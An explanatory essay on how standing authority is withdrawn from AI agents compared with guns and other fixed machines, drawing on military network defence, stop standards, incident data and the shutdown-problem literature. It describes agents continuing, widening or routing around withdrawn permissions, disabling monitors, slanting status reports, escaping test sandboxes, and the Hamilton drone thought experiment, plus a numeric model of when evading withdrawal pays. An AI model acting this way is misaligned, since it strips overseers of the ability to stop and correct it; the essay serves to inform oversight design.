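# Withdrawing standing authority from AI agents and from fixed automatic systems

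## Standing authority and the ways to withdraw it

Standing authority is permission granted in advance for a class of actions, within stated limits, without a human approving each one. For example, a direct debit lets an electricity company collect what a customer owes every month without asking each time. Armed forces give standing authority to people through orders that hold until further notice. They have long given something like it to machines, such as a gun that fires on any object meeting preset criteria, and are now starting to give it to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that is connected to tools and accounts and chooses its own steps towards a goal.

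Whoever grants an authority may want to end it, in whole or in part, before it lapses. This is withdrawal, which computer engineers usually call revocation. A switch is enough to withdraw the gun's authority, but an agent may keep going, take more authority than anyone gave it, or find another way to act. People disagree about whether agents have a reason to do these things or only habits left by training, and the answer affects which methods of withdrawal a commander can trust.

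Instead of giving an agent standing authority, people can approve each of its actions. The agent proposes to cut a computer off from the network, for example, and does so only if a person accepts. Withdrawal is easy, since the person only has to stop accepting, but waiting for approval takes time. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the US Army wants a system called IRON that acts by itself when suspicious activity on the Army's network passes set thresholds, for instance by isolating a computer or blocking traffic, and that files a ticket for every action. The Army's sensors produce more data than its analysts can work through, and the delay gives attackers more time to act.

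Many tasks could be handled either way. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said that his staff ask of each one whether the agent may do it alone or a person should still check the work. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), he added that a human stays in the loop on all of the work for now, and that the agents will get more autonomy as they prove themselves. The distinction is also less clear than it looks, because an operator who accepts forty requests an hour without reading them has in effect granted standing authority without stating any limits.

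### Two defences at one base

Suppose a military base has an automatic gun and a network-defence agent.

The gun's radar measures the speed, heading and size of whatever approaches. A computer compares the readings with criteria that technicians entered earlier, and the gun fires if they match. The gun is a fixed automatic system, which means that people set its response to each input beforehand and that it does not represent its operator or its off switch. A machine represents something if it has an internal state that stands for that thing and affects what the machine does. The gun has such a state for an incoming missile but not for the duty officer who can shut it down. When the officer turns it off, it stays off, and engineers have written standards for how stop controls of that kind must work.

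The agent's goal is to keep intruders off the base's computers. The commander has authorised it, until midnight, to isolate computers (cut them off from the rest of the network) and to change firewall rules, which determine what traffic may pass between one network and another. At 14:00 the commander withdraws that authority because, say, the isolations are holding up a supply convoy. The agent has by then set other things going. A delegate is another agent, program or scheduled job that an agent has set to work under its authority, and at 14:00 the position is this:

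- One delegate is searching the supply office's computers and isolating any that look suspicious.
- Another delegate is watching incoming traffic and blocking addresses.
- A scheduled job, which will not start until 18:00, is due to isolate every computer that lacks the latest security update.
- The agent itself is replacing the firewall rules between the base and a contractor. It has deleted the old rules and loaded about half of the new ones.

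### How an agent is built, and where its authority sits

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that passes it information and carries out the actions it requests. In the base's agent they work together in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model a text that contains the goal, the limits, recent events and a list of the available tools.
2. The model, usually a large language model, returns a text. That text may include a request, such as to isolate a certain computer.
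3. The harness checks the request against whatever rules its builders gave it and, if the request passes, calls the tool.
4. The tool contacts the system that does the work, here the firewall or the network controller, and presents a credential: a key, token or account that a computer system accepts as proof of permission.
5. The harness adds the result to the text, and the loop starts again.

The model only produces text, so any effect on the firewall depends on what the harness does with that text and what the credential permits. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, explains that real systems add memory, outside data sources and, in some cases, the ability to create further agents for parts of a task.

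The agent's authority is spread across several places. The words "until midnight" are in the text that goes to the model. The harness has a list of permitted tools. The firewall and the network controller each accept a credential, and the two delegates may have credentials of their own. If the commander strikes out the words, the credentials still work. By contrast, cutting the power to the gun's firing circuit leaves no other copy of its permission.

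The agencies also warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up and then relies on the stored answer, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow". The same flaw would let the base's agent go on changing rules at 14:05, through no fault of its own, because the firewall would still be using the morning's answer. The agencies object to shared keys because thieves can steal them, but shared keys also make withdrawal clumsy, since cancelling a key that four agents use cuts off all four. Nobody can cancel a credential without knowing that it exists. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* covers a proposed project at NIST, the US standards institute, to log agents' actions so that investigators can trace each one to the agent that took it and to the human who delegated the permission.

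### What "switching it off" can mean

For an agent, the phrase covers four separate acts.

The commander can send a stop order, a message telling the agent to stop. In the loop above, it arrives at the first step as more text for the model, so it works only if the agent complies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that even a convincing instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can go on using its tools. The advantage of a stop order over the other routes is that an agent that complies can use its record of what it was doing to recall its delegates and put the firewall in order before it stops.

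Technicians can instead end the process (the running program), which breaks the loop whether or not the model would have complied. But the delegates may be separate programs on other machines, and the 18:00 job is waiting in a scheduler that has no connection to the agent's process. The harness may also restart if somebody configured it to do so after a crash.

Cancelling the agent's credentials works at the fourth step. The model can keep producing requests and the harness can keep forwarding them, but the firewall will reject every one, as long as it checks the credential each time.

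Withdrawing authority does not affect work that the agent has already started or finished. The computers it isolated before 14:00 are still cut off, and somebody has to reconnect them. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* reports that the Army's requirements for IRON include a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at the higher response tiers within seconds, and a separate "undo" function that reverses commands the agents have triggered. How much can be undone depends on the action. Technicians can reconnect a computer in a minute, but they cannot recover the hours that the supply office lost, and no one can recall a shell that the gun has fired.

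A fifth route is expiry, in which an authority lapses at a set time unless someone renews it. It requires no action at 14:00, and it ends an authority that everyone has forgotten about. The Army applies the idea to single actions too, since the commands it wants from IRON include temporary firewall blocks. How much expiry helps depends on the length of the term. The base's grant runs to midnight, so expiry would not end it for another ten hours. An hourly grant would cut the wait to an hour at most, but a broken communications link could then prevent renewal and end the base's network defence in the middle of an attack.

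Each route on its own leaves the base in a different state:

| Route | The agent | The two running delegates | The 18:00 job | The half-made firewall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | Stops if it complies | Stop if the agent recalls them | Runs unless the agent cancels it | The agent can finish or reverse it, if the order allows |
| Ending the process | Stops | May run on | Runs | Stays half made |
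| Cancelling the agent's credentials | Runs, but its requests fail | Fail only if they use the same credentials | Fails only if it uses the same credentials | Stays half made, and the agent can no longer repair it |
| Halting and undoing work | Runs, and can start new work | Stop | Technicians delete it | Technicians finish or reverse it |
| Expiry at midnight | Keeps its authority for ten hours | Keep working | Runs | The agent finishes it |

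Every method in the table has drawbacks, which is why Homeland Security Newswire argues for a stand-down drill. The organisation tells the agent to stand down, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. The organisation must also run the drill on agents working as a team, because testing one agent at a time can miss what several do together. The drill is useful because it examines the systems instead of relying on the agent's own report.

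### Narrowing the authority while the mission continues

The commander may not want to turn the agent off, because intruders are still a threat at 14:00 and the complaint is only about the isolations. Partial withdrawal narrows the agent's authority while the mission continues. The commander could remove its power to isolate computers but leave its firewall powers, put the supply network off limits, or require approval for each isolation. The Army wants something similar in IRON, where administrators could manually adjust the "confidence thresholds" that determine which responses the system may make.

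Withdrawing part of a system's authority is harder than stopping the system completely, and it is harder with an AI agent than with an automatic gun. If technicians narrow the gun's field of fire, it fires in a smaller field and otherwise works as before. The agent still has its goal, working credentials and a set of tools, but fewer permitted ways to reach the goal. Some of those may have nearly the same effect as the ones withdrawn. For example, an agent that may no longer isolate a computer could achieve much the same result with a firewall rule that blocks all traffic to it. The commander wants the agent to keep running, so ending its process is no help. The commander can tell the agent about the new limits and build them into its credentials, but the credentials will block only the substitutes the commander foresaw.

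### Three behaviours and two explanations

An agent can overstep a withdrawal in three ways. It can keep using the authority, such as by isolating more computers at 14:10. It can widen the authority, such as by extending its searches to the base hospital, which the commander never put in its charge. It can also go around the limits and reach the forbidden result by other means, such as the firewall rule that has the same effect as isolating a computer. Real agents have gone around limits. Homeland Security Newswire reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in internal security tests found ways past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

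Non-compliance is a narrower term for continuing, postponing or refusing after a stop order, whatever the cause. Some of what happens at the base after 14:00 falls outside this definition. If the agent stops at once and the 18:00 job runs because nobody deleted it, whoever planned the withdrawal is at fault.

When the agent itself oversteps, there are two possible explanations. One is that its goal gives it an incentive to keep or extend its authority. In a simple example from the agencies' guidance, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates, because updates require reboots and reboots reduce uptime. It could do this without having been trained to dislike updates. By the same reasoning, the agent at the base would fail at its goal if it gave up its firewall powers, because it could not keep intruders out without them.

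The other explanation is a learned tendency, which produces behaviour without the model working it out from a goal. If a developer trains a model on thousands of tasks and rewards it for finishing them, the model may complete the firewall change after the stop order, much as a typist finishes a word after time is called. It might do so even where finishing serves no purpose.

An agent can overstep because of an incentive, a habit or both, and the two causes can look identical in a single log. If the cause is an incentive, the overstepping should fade when stopping would not set back the goal, and it should grow as agents get better at planning. Overstepping from habit might not depend on the stakes, and could come and go with the wording of the order. The remedies also differ, since more training might remove a habit, whereas an incentive comes back with every goal that the authority serves.

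### Why armed forces face the question now

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January that lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects". The second, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Secretary of War wanted a first demonstration of each project within six months, and he ordered his officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend.

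The network the department has launched is more modest than "kill chain execution" suggests. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. They state that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". By this account, its agents have standing authority to read and advise but not to fire. Withdrawing that authority would still mean finding every system the agents can read, though a mistake would do less immediate harm than one at the base's firewall.

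In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that the department had deployed over 60,000 AI agents through GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models. The uses he mentioned were looking up the US Code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict. The number is large but needs careful reading, because an agent that answers questions about statutes has little authority to withdraw.

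Standing authority to act is closest in network defence. IRON is the real counterpart of the base's agent, and Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, told the conference that DefenseScoop covered that such agents would respond alongside a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed a project called ECHOTRIBBLE, through which the Army is also looking at attack. The joint guidance, however, which the department's own National Security Agency helped issue in May, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

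Under the January memorandum, the department wants its forces to have the latest models within 30 days of public release, and it makes this a primary criterion for buying them. When a new model goes into the old harness, the credentials, expiry times and kill switches carry over, but the old model's learned tendencies may not. A stand-down drill that an agent passed one month is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent will behave with a new model the next month.

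## Why a fixed automatic system stays off

When the duty officer switches off the base's gun, it stays off because its behaviour does not depend on whether it is about to be switched off, and because nothing it can do affects the switch.

The gun's computer applies a fixed function f(x, c) to the radar's current readings, x, and the criteria that technicians entered beforehand, c. The result is either "fire" or "hold". The function does not include p, the chance that the officer will turn the gun off within the next minute. The gun therefore responds to the same readings in the same way whether p is zero or 90%, and it does not fire sooner when a shutdown is likely. The gun can turn, raise its barrel and fire, but none of these movements operates the switch in the control room.

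The network-defence agent differs on both counts. Its input is text, which can include the commander's order or an email hinting that the order is coming, so its behaviour can vary with p. This requires no elaborate scheming, since a model that responds to text may respond to that text too. The agent also has some ability to interfere with the technicians' tools for stopping it, because those tools run on the network whose firewall rules it can change.

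Suppose the gun has a backup battery that an engineer designed to take over whenever the mains supply fails. If an officer cuts the mains, the gun will keep working. This can look like resistance, but the battery would take over in the same way if a storm cut the supply. Once the officer cuts the battery too, the gun has no other source of power and stays off.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers who design stop controls worry about momentum and faults. They do not worry about opposition from the machine. The International Electrotechnical Commission distinguishes three categories of stop in IEC 60204-1, its standard for the electrical equipment of machinery:

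- Category 0 removes power at once from the actuators, the motors and other parts that produce movement. Schneider Electric, which makes such controls, calls this an uncontrolled stop. The machine coasts until friction halts it.
- Category 1 leaves the power on while the machine brakes and removes it once the machine has stopped.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on afterwards. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a robot maker's manual, adds that the robot keeps to its planned path as it stops.

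The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

These standards are for industrial machinery, and a military gun has its own safety rules, but the same choices apply. A category 0 stop would end the firing but might leave a heavy mount swinging. A category 1 stop would use the motors to bring the barrel to rest before cutting the power. A category 2 stop would hold the barrel still with the power on, ready to resume.

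Holding the gun like that would not be acceptable in an emergency. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary entry, allows categories 0 and 1 for a shutdown in the event of danger and rules out category 2. A machine that still has power can move again if its controls fail. A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, quotes the standard's requirements that "a single human action" set off the stop and that the stop override all other functions. Resetting the button must not restart the machine, so someone has to start it again as a separate step. Engineers at chemical plants commonly go further and design the automatic shutdown so that a loss of power or signal, even from a severed cable, stops the plant and moves the process towards a safe state.

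A category 1 stop relies on the machine more than a category 0 stop. For a second or two after the officer presses the button, the motors have enough power to swing the gun back towards a target. This is safe because the braking sequence is as fixed as the firing criteria. Letting the agent finish its half-made firewall change before it stops is a similar arrangement, since it leaves the agent with working credentials for several minutes and relies on it to use them for nothing else.

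### Withholding the ability to arm

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The crew who look after the weapon do not normally have the code. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 for American weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, where an ally's troops, a rogue officer or an invading army might otherwise have been able to use one. Later versions lock up after a limited number of wrong codes.

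An off switch disables a machine that can otherwise act, whereas the link keeps a weapon disabled until someone enables it. If communications fail, the gun is still authorized to fire, but the bomb stays locked. This also means that a commander who cannot get the code to the crew cannot use the weapon. The link has no effect once the crew has armed and released the bomb, so it can withhold authority but is a poor way to recall it.

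The designers limited the number of guesses because they expected intelligent opposition from thieves and disloyal crews. They never had to consider it from the bomb, which does not guess codes or keep a copy when an officer types one in. An agent's credentials serve a similar purpose to the code, but they are stored in the software through which the agent acts, and a badly built harness may leave them where the model can read them.

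### Six assumptions

Stop buttons and permissive action links work because certain things are true of the machine. Nobody bothers to write them down for a gun. Written out, they are:

1. The machine does not anticipate the stop.
2. It does not act beforehand to prevent the stop.
3. Its authority sits in one place.
4. Ending its process ends its effects.
5. It has no delegates.
6. Its status report is not shaped to keep it running.

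These assumptions come from asking what would have to be different about a machine for a sound stop button to fail when an officer presses it. Engineers who test the button on Monday can reasonably rely on it on Friday only if the machine meets two conditions. It must not anticipate the stop (1), since a machine that could tell a test from the real thing might stop only in tests. It must also not act beforehand (2), since a machine that could alter its own wiring might have done so by Friday. The two assumptions are separate because a system can disable its stop without having foreseen it.

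 An agent with a habit of closing programs it does not recognise could shut down the program that monitors it while tidying up.

Removing power from the actuators works only if the machine has no other way to act (3). The officer then walks away, which is sensible only if nothing carries on after the gun stops (4) and no other machine continues the gun's work (5). The officer knows the gun is off because a lamp on the panel has gone out. The lamp can fail, but it is no more likely to fail when an accurate reading would lead someone to shut down the gun (6).

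The base's agent breaks assumptions 3, 4 and 5 through its scattered credentials, isolated computers and delegates, without opposing anyone. These problems come from how people built and deployed the agent, so people can address them by keeping a register of credentials and delegates and by writing undo functions. A system that anticipates the stop, acts against it or slants its reports is harder to repair, because this behavior also makes the other repairs unreliable. For example, a technician who relies on the agent to list its delegates will miss any that it leaves out.

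### Machines that keep going without trying to

Fixed systems do sometimes keep running while people struggle to stop them. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million this way. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, settled the case.

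Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody retested the function. When flagged orders reached the missed server that morning, Power Peg started and kept sending orders to the market because the counter no longer stopped it. It produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes.

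Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. The old code on those servers then began responding to the flag too, which made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error, but staff missed the warning because they did not generally read messages of that type.

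The problem spread because Knight's staff changed the servers, and the software did nothing to stay on, though to someone watching the screens it could have looked like a program that spread when people fought it. Knight's monitoring tool gave inaccurate figures that day because heavy trading delayed it, not because it was trying to keep the router running. Disconnecting the router would have ended the orders but not their effects (4), since Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

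Shutting down a system can cause harm when something else depends on it. Perez describes the July 2013 accident at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where an engineer had parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. Too few hand brakes were on to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. That left no running locomotive to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people.

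A computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, has no single switch (3). Each copy can make more copies whether or not the original survives (5), so a worm can keep spreading after its author dies. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread much faster than he had intended. According to the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, the worm queried each computer to see whether it already held a copy. Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes" response, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. When he saw the damage, he and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but they arrived too late because the network was clogged.

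Morris himself anticipated that people would try to stop the worm, and he built in the one-in-seven rule as a countermeasure. The worm kept to one in seven whatever the administrators did. Similarly, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests, so the cars' reports about themselves helped to keep them on sale (6). As Perez points out, the company's managers and engineers were behind the scheme, not the cars. People can build their own foresight into a fixed machine, but the machine doesn't change after they finish it, so an opponent who works out the rule can beat it for good.

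### Blocking one route

An observer can tell these systems from an agent that works around its limits by blocking one route to a result and seeing whether the system looks for another. The test does not require knowing what goes on inside the system.

If technicians narrow the gun's field of fire and a missile comes through the closed sector, the gun does not fire. If Knight's staff had cut the router's connection to the exchanges, the router would not have tried to connect through another broker. Morris's worm had several ways of getting into a computer and tried them in turn, but Morris had written the list. Once every method on it was blocked, the worm could not get in, even if some other way in was open. The gun's backup battery is likewise a single alternative that its designers supplied. An agent differs because it may find a route that nobody gave it.

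Technicians could run the test on the base's agent in a copy of the network, removing its power to isolate computers and then simulating an infected one. If the agent reports the problem and asks for permission, it has treated the block as a limit, but if it writes a firewall rule to cut off all of that computer's traffic, it has found a substitute. The technicians would need many runs, because a model's output varies. They would also need to compare these with runs in which the agent still had the power, because it might write such firewall rules even then.

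Operators often want an agent to look for another route, for example by redirecting traffic when a cable fails. It becomes a problem when the agent treats a withdrawn permission like a broken cable. The test is therefore worth running in two versions, one in which the block looks like a fault and one in which the agent learns that the commander has withdrawn the permission. The commander wants an agent that works around the block in the first version and stops in the second.

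An agent that works around both has failed, but the failure does not show whether an incentive or a learned tendency caused it. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by varying the stakes and wording in experiments with stop orders. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the agent may have had no other route or may have recognised the test. Perez notes that models in such experiments often suspect they are being tested.

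### The same assumptions in the rules

Lawmakers have mostly written rules for machines like the gun. The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover the base, but its wording illustrates how legislators picture a stop.

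The words "safe state" allow for cases like Lac-Mégantic, where halting a machine is itself dangerous. A stop button is harder to fit to a system like the base's agent, because no single way of withdrawing its authority deals with everything it has set going. The Act does not settle who may order a halt or on what evidence. As Perez reads it, the company that supplies the system must build in the ability to stop it, the organisation using the system must arrange the oversight, and no public authority may press the button. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, does address systems that work against their limits, calling for built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". Recitals guide interpretation but do not impose duties.

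The US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, similarly call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the department's Directive 3000.09 on weapons with autonomous functions, requires the controls to give operators feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 rewrite also added ethical principles that new weapons programmes must follow.

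These requirements are sound for the gun but insufficient for an agent. Operators can deactivate a system that "demonstrates" unintended behaviour only if they notice the behaviour, and to notice an agent's behaviour they may depend on its own account of what it has been doing (6).

The directive is due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* confirms that the order applied to the January 2023 version. Analysts disagreed about how much to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat a software-run kill chain as a weapon system in itself, while Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need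 an Overhaul* favours a more modest update. The dispute matters for withdrawal because the definition determines what an operator has to be able to deactivate. A switch on the gun is enough if only the gun counts as the weapon, but if the weapon is the whole chain of software from sensor to shot, the operator needs a way to stop all of it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In his study, revised on 4 October 2026, Perez tries to work out what the law would need to require for four kinds of stop, and he gives a typical case of each.

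The escalator is the simplest case. The danger is visible, anyone may press the stop button, and stopping is usually safe. All six assumptions hold. Even so, in February 2026 a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past without pressing the button, and he died ten days later.

Abruptly halting a process plant, such as a refinery, can release the heat and pressure that the process was controlling, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order.

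On a railway, stopping one train endangers the one behind it, and the power to stop is divided between passengers, drivers and controllers. Early railways sent a guard back along the line from a stopped train to lay small explosive charges on the rails and warn the next driver. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger.

Perez's last case is the AI agent, whose authority is divided among the developer, the organisation using it and the companies that run the infrastructure. Stopping it can involve all the difficulties of the plant and the railway, and the agent may also resist being stopped.

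He then examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service, or to build in the capacity to stop one. Of those, only the EU AI Act, one South Korean statute and Vietnam's AI law apply to a running system. The others mostly let an authority suspend a service or require a company to withdraw it. No American law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system, though a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would if passed.

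Perez studied what happens in practice using the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He developed his method on 80 incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 using instructions he had fixed beforehand. The models recorded what, if anything, had stopped each system and whether anyone could have stopped it. When they disagreed, Perez decided the case himself or applied rules he had registered in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

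In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Institutions stopped it in 209 of the other 241, for example when a company withdrew a product or a regulator or court intervened. A technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing in the data to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32. Perez classified none of the incidents as impossible to stop. In 340 of the 972, someone had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, no one had a means, and in 506 of these he judged that the technology existed but the legal or institutional authority was missing.

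The 80% figure describes reported harms, and the proportion among all faulty AI systems could be quite different. The database collects things that went wrong, and a system that somebody switched off in time is less likely to make the news. Perez's rules also exclude withdrawals made after the harm is complete, so a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 is a "no stop" case, although it was over before anyone could have intervened.

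The models' classifications are also uncertain. Claude and Codex agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but they would often have agreed by chance because most incidents had no stop. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.46, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed on whether a stop was feasible in 60% of cases. Perez also checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly from the harder ones, and changed the answer in five. Still, the no-stop rate was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, with no rule or correction applied, so the finding that few harmful systems were stopped looks fairly solid.

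The finding about missing legal authority is less certain. Perez instructed the models to treat AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, and the database holds many such cases. The pattern also reverses for "agentic" systems, which are the closest to the base's agent. Perez defined these as systems that pursue an objective over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars. When there was no means of stopping such a system, the gap was technical in 30 cases and legal in 5. Agentic systems were still stopped more often than simple tools, in 32% of incidents against 18%, but the models were least consistent in rating how autonomous a system was.

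Perez classed only two incidents in the database as resistance. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. Cruise said the car had moved on to a safer place to pull over, which would make the move a fixed response to a traffic stop. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers and, in Perez's words, "resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it". Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Neither system clearly foresaw a stop and acted to prevent it. The data end in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment.

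## The argument that a mission gives an agent reason to keep its authority

Unlike the gun, the base's network-defence agent may foresee a withdrawal, and there is a well-known argument that it would gain something by preventing one. The argument has five premises:

1. The agent picks its actions by how well they serve its goal.
2. Losing authority would serve the goal worse than keeping it.
3. The agent can affect whether it loses authority.
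4. Doing so costs less, measured by the goal, than it gains.
5. Nothing else in the goal outweighs the gain.

An agent that satisfies all five premises has an incentive to keep its authority, but only in the sense that evading a withdrawal serves its goal better than accepting one. It may still accept because it overlooks the opportunity to evade or reasons badly. Any of the premises can fail, so the argument applies only to some agents on some missions, and much of the disagreement is about which ones.

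The argument does not assume that the agent wants to survive. Suppose the commander shuts the agent down at 14:00 and gives its mission and credentials to a newer agent that does the job better. The argument gives the old agent no reason to object, because its goal is better served. If the commander instead leaves the agent running but takes away its firewall powers, the argument gives it a reason to keep them because they help it carry out its mission, even though nothing threatens its existence. Most of the literature is about shutdown because shutting a machine down takes away all of its authority at once.

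### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care, because it can't play chess while it is off. He also expected such systems to protect their goals from change and to acquire resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that "drives" here refers to proposed tendencies in behaviour, not to biological instincts.

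In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes a shorter version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

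Nate Soares and colleagues turned this into an engineering problem in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists their requirements for what they called a corrigible agent. The agent should tolerate or assist programmers who try to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving them, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as the system changes.

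Rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button doesn't reliably remove its reason to interfere, as Soares and colleagues pointed out. If the reward is 60 for shutting down and 100 for the mission, the agent does better by keeping people away from the button. If the reward for shutting down is 120, it does better by provoking someone into pressing it. The agent has nothing to gain either way only if the two rewards are equal.

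### The incentive in numbers

An agent might value its mission at 100, in whatever units its goal uses, and put the chance that the commander will withdraw its authority at 0.3. If withdrawal means the mission achieves nothing, the agent can expect 0.7 × 100 = 70 by carrying on. If it could rule out withdrawal by a step that reduces the mission's value by 5, perhaps by taking time from the mission, it could expect 95. Evasion would therefore gain it 25.

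If V is the value of the mission, p the chance of withdrawal and c the value lost by evading withdrawal, the agent gains pV − c by evading. The gun's firing function did not include p, but the agent's gain depends heavily on it. If the agent put the chance of withdrawal at only 0.05, the gain would be zero.

Operators might try to deter evasion with a penalty. If the penalty is 60 and they catch the agent half the time, the expected penalty is 30, and evasion leaves the agent 5 worse off. But if the same agent is given a mission worth 200 and the penalty stays the same, evasion again leaves it 25 better off.

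| Mission value | Expected loss from withdrawal | Cost of evading | Expected penalty | Net gain from evading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 5 | none | 25 |
| 100 | 30 | 5 | 30 | −5 |
| 200 | 60 | 5 | 30 | 25 |

With these figures, the agent gains by evading on any mission worth more than about 117. Developers who set the penalty once could pass that point without noticing if their customers later use the agent for more important work. To deter evasion on a mission worth 200, the penalty would have to exceed 110. The chance of detection matters just as much. If operators catch the agent 40% of the time instead of 50%, it gains by evading even on the original mission, though only by 1. An agent that plans better will presumably also be better at avoiding detection.

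In other ways the example makes evasion look more attractive than it often would be. It assumes that evasion always works. If evasion worked half the time, the gain without a penalty would fall from 25 to 10. The example also assumes that withdrawal ruins the mission. If the commander took away only the power to isolate computers, and the mission was still worth 80 with the firewall powers alone, the agent would stand to lose 20, and evasion would gain 1. So partial withdrawal gives the agent much less reason to evade than a complete stop does. But if a substitute such as the firewall rule takes no extra effort, even a small gain is a reason to use it.

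Figures like these show which quantities matter and in which direction, but nobody can measure such figures in a real agent, which may have no single score.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. In his account, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had the final say over each strike. The operator's refusals cost the drone points, so it killed the operator. Its trainers then taught it that killing the operator would lose it points, so it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send refusals.

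Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the story, which news outlets had reported as a real simulation, was a thought experiment. The Air Force had never run such a test, in simulation or otherwise.

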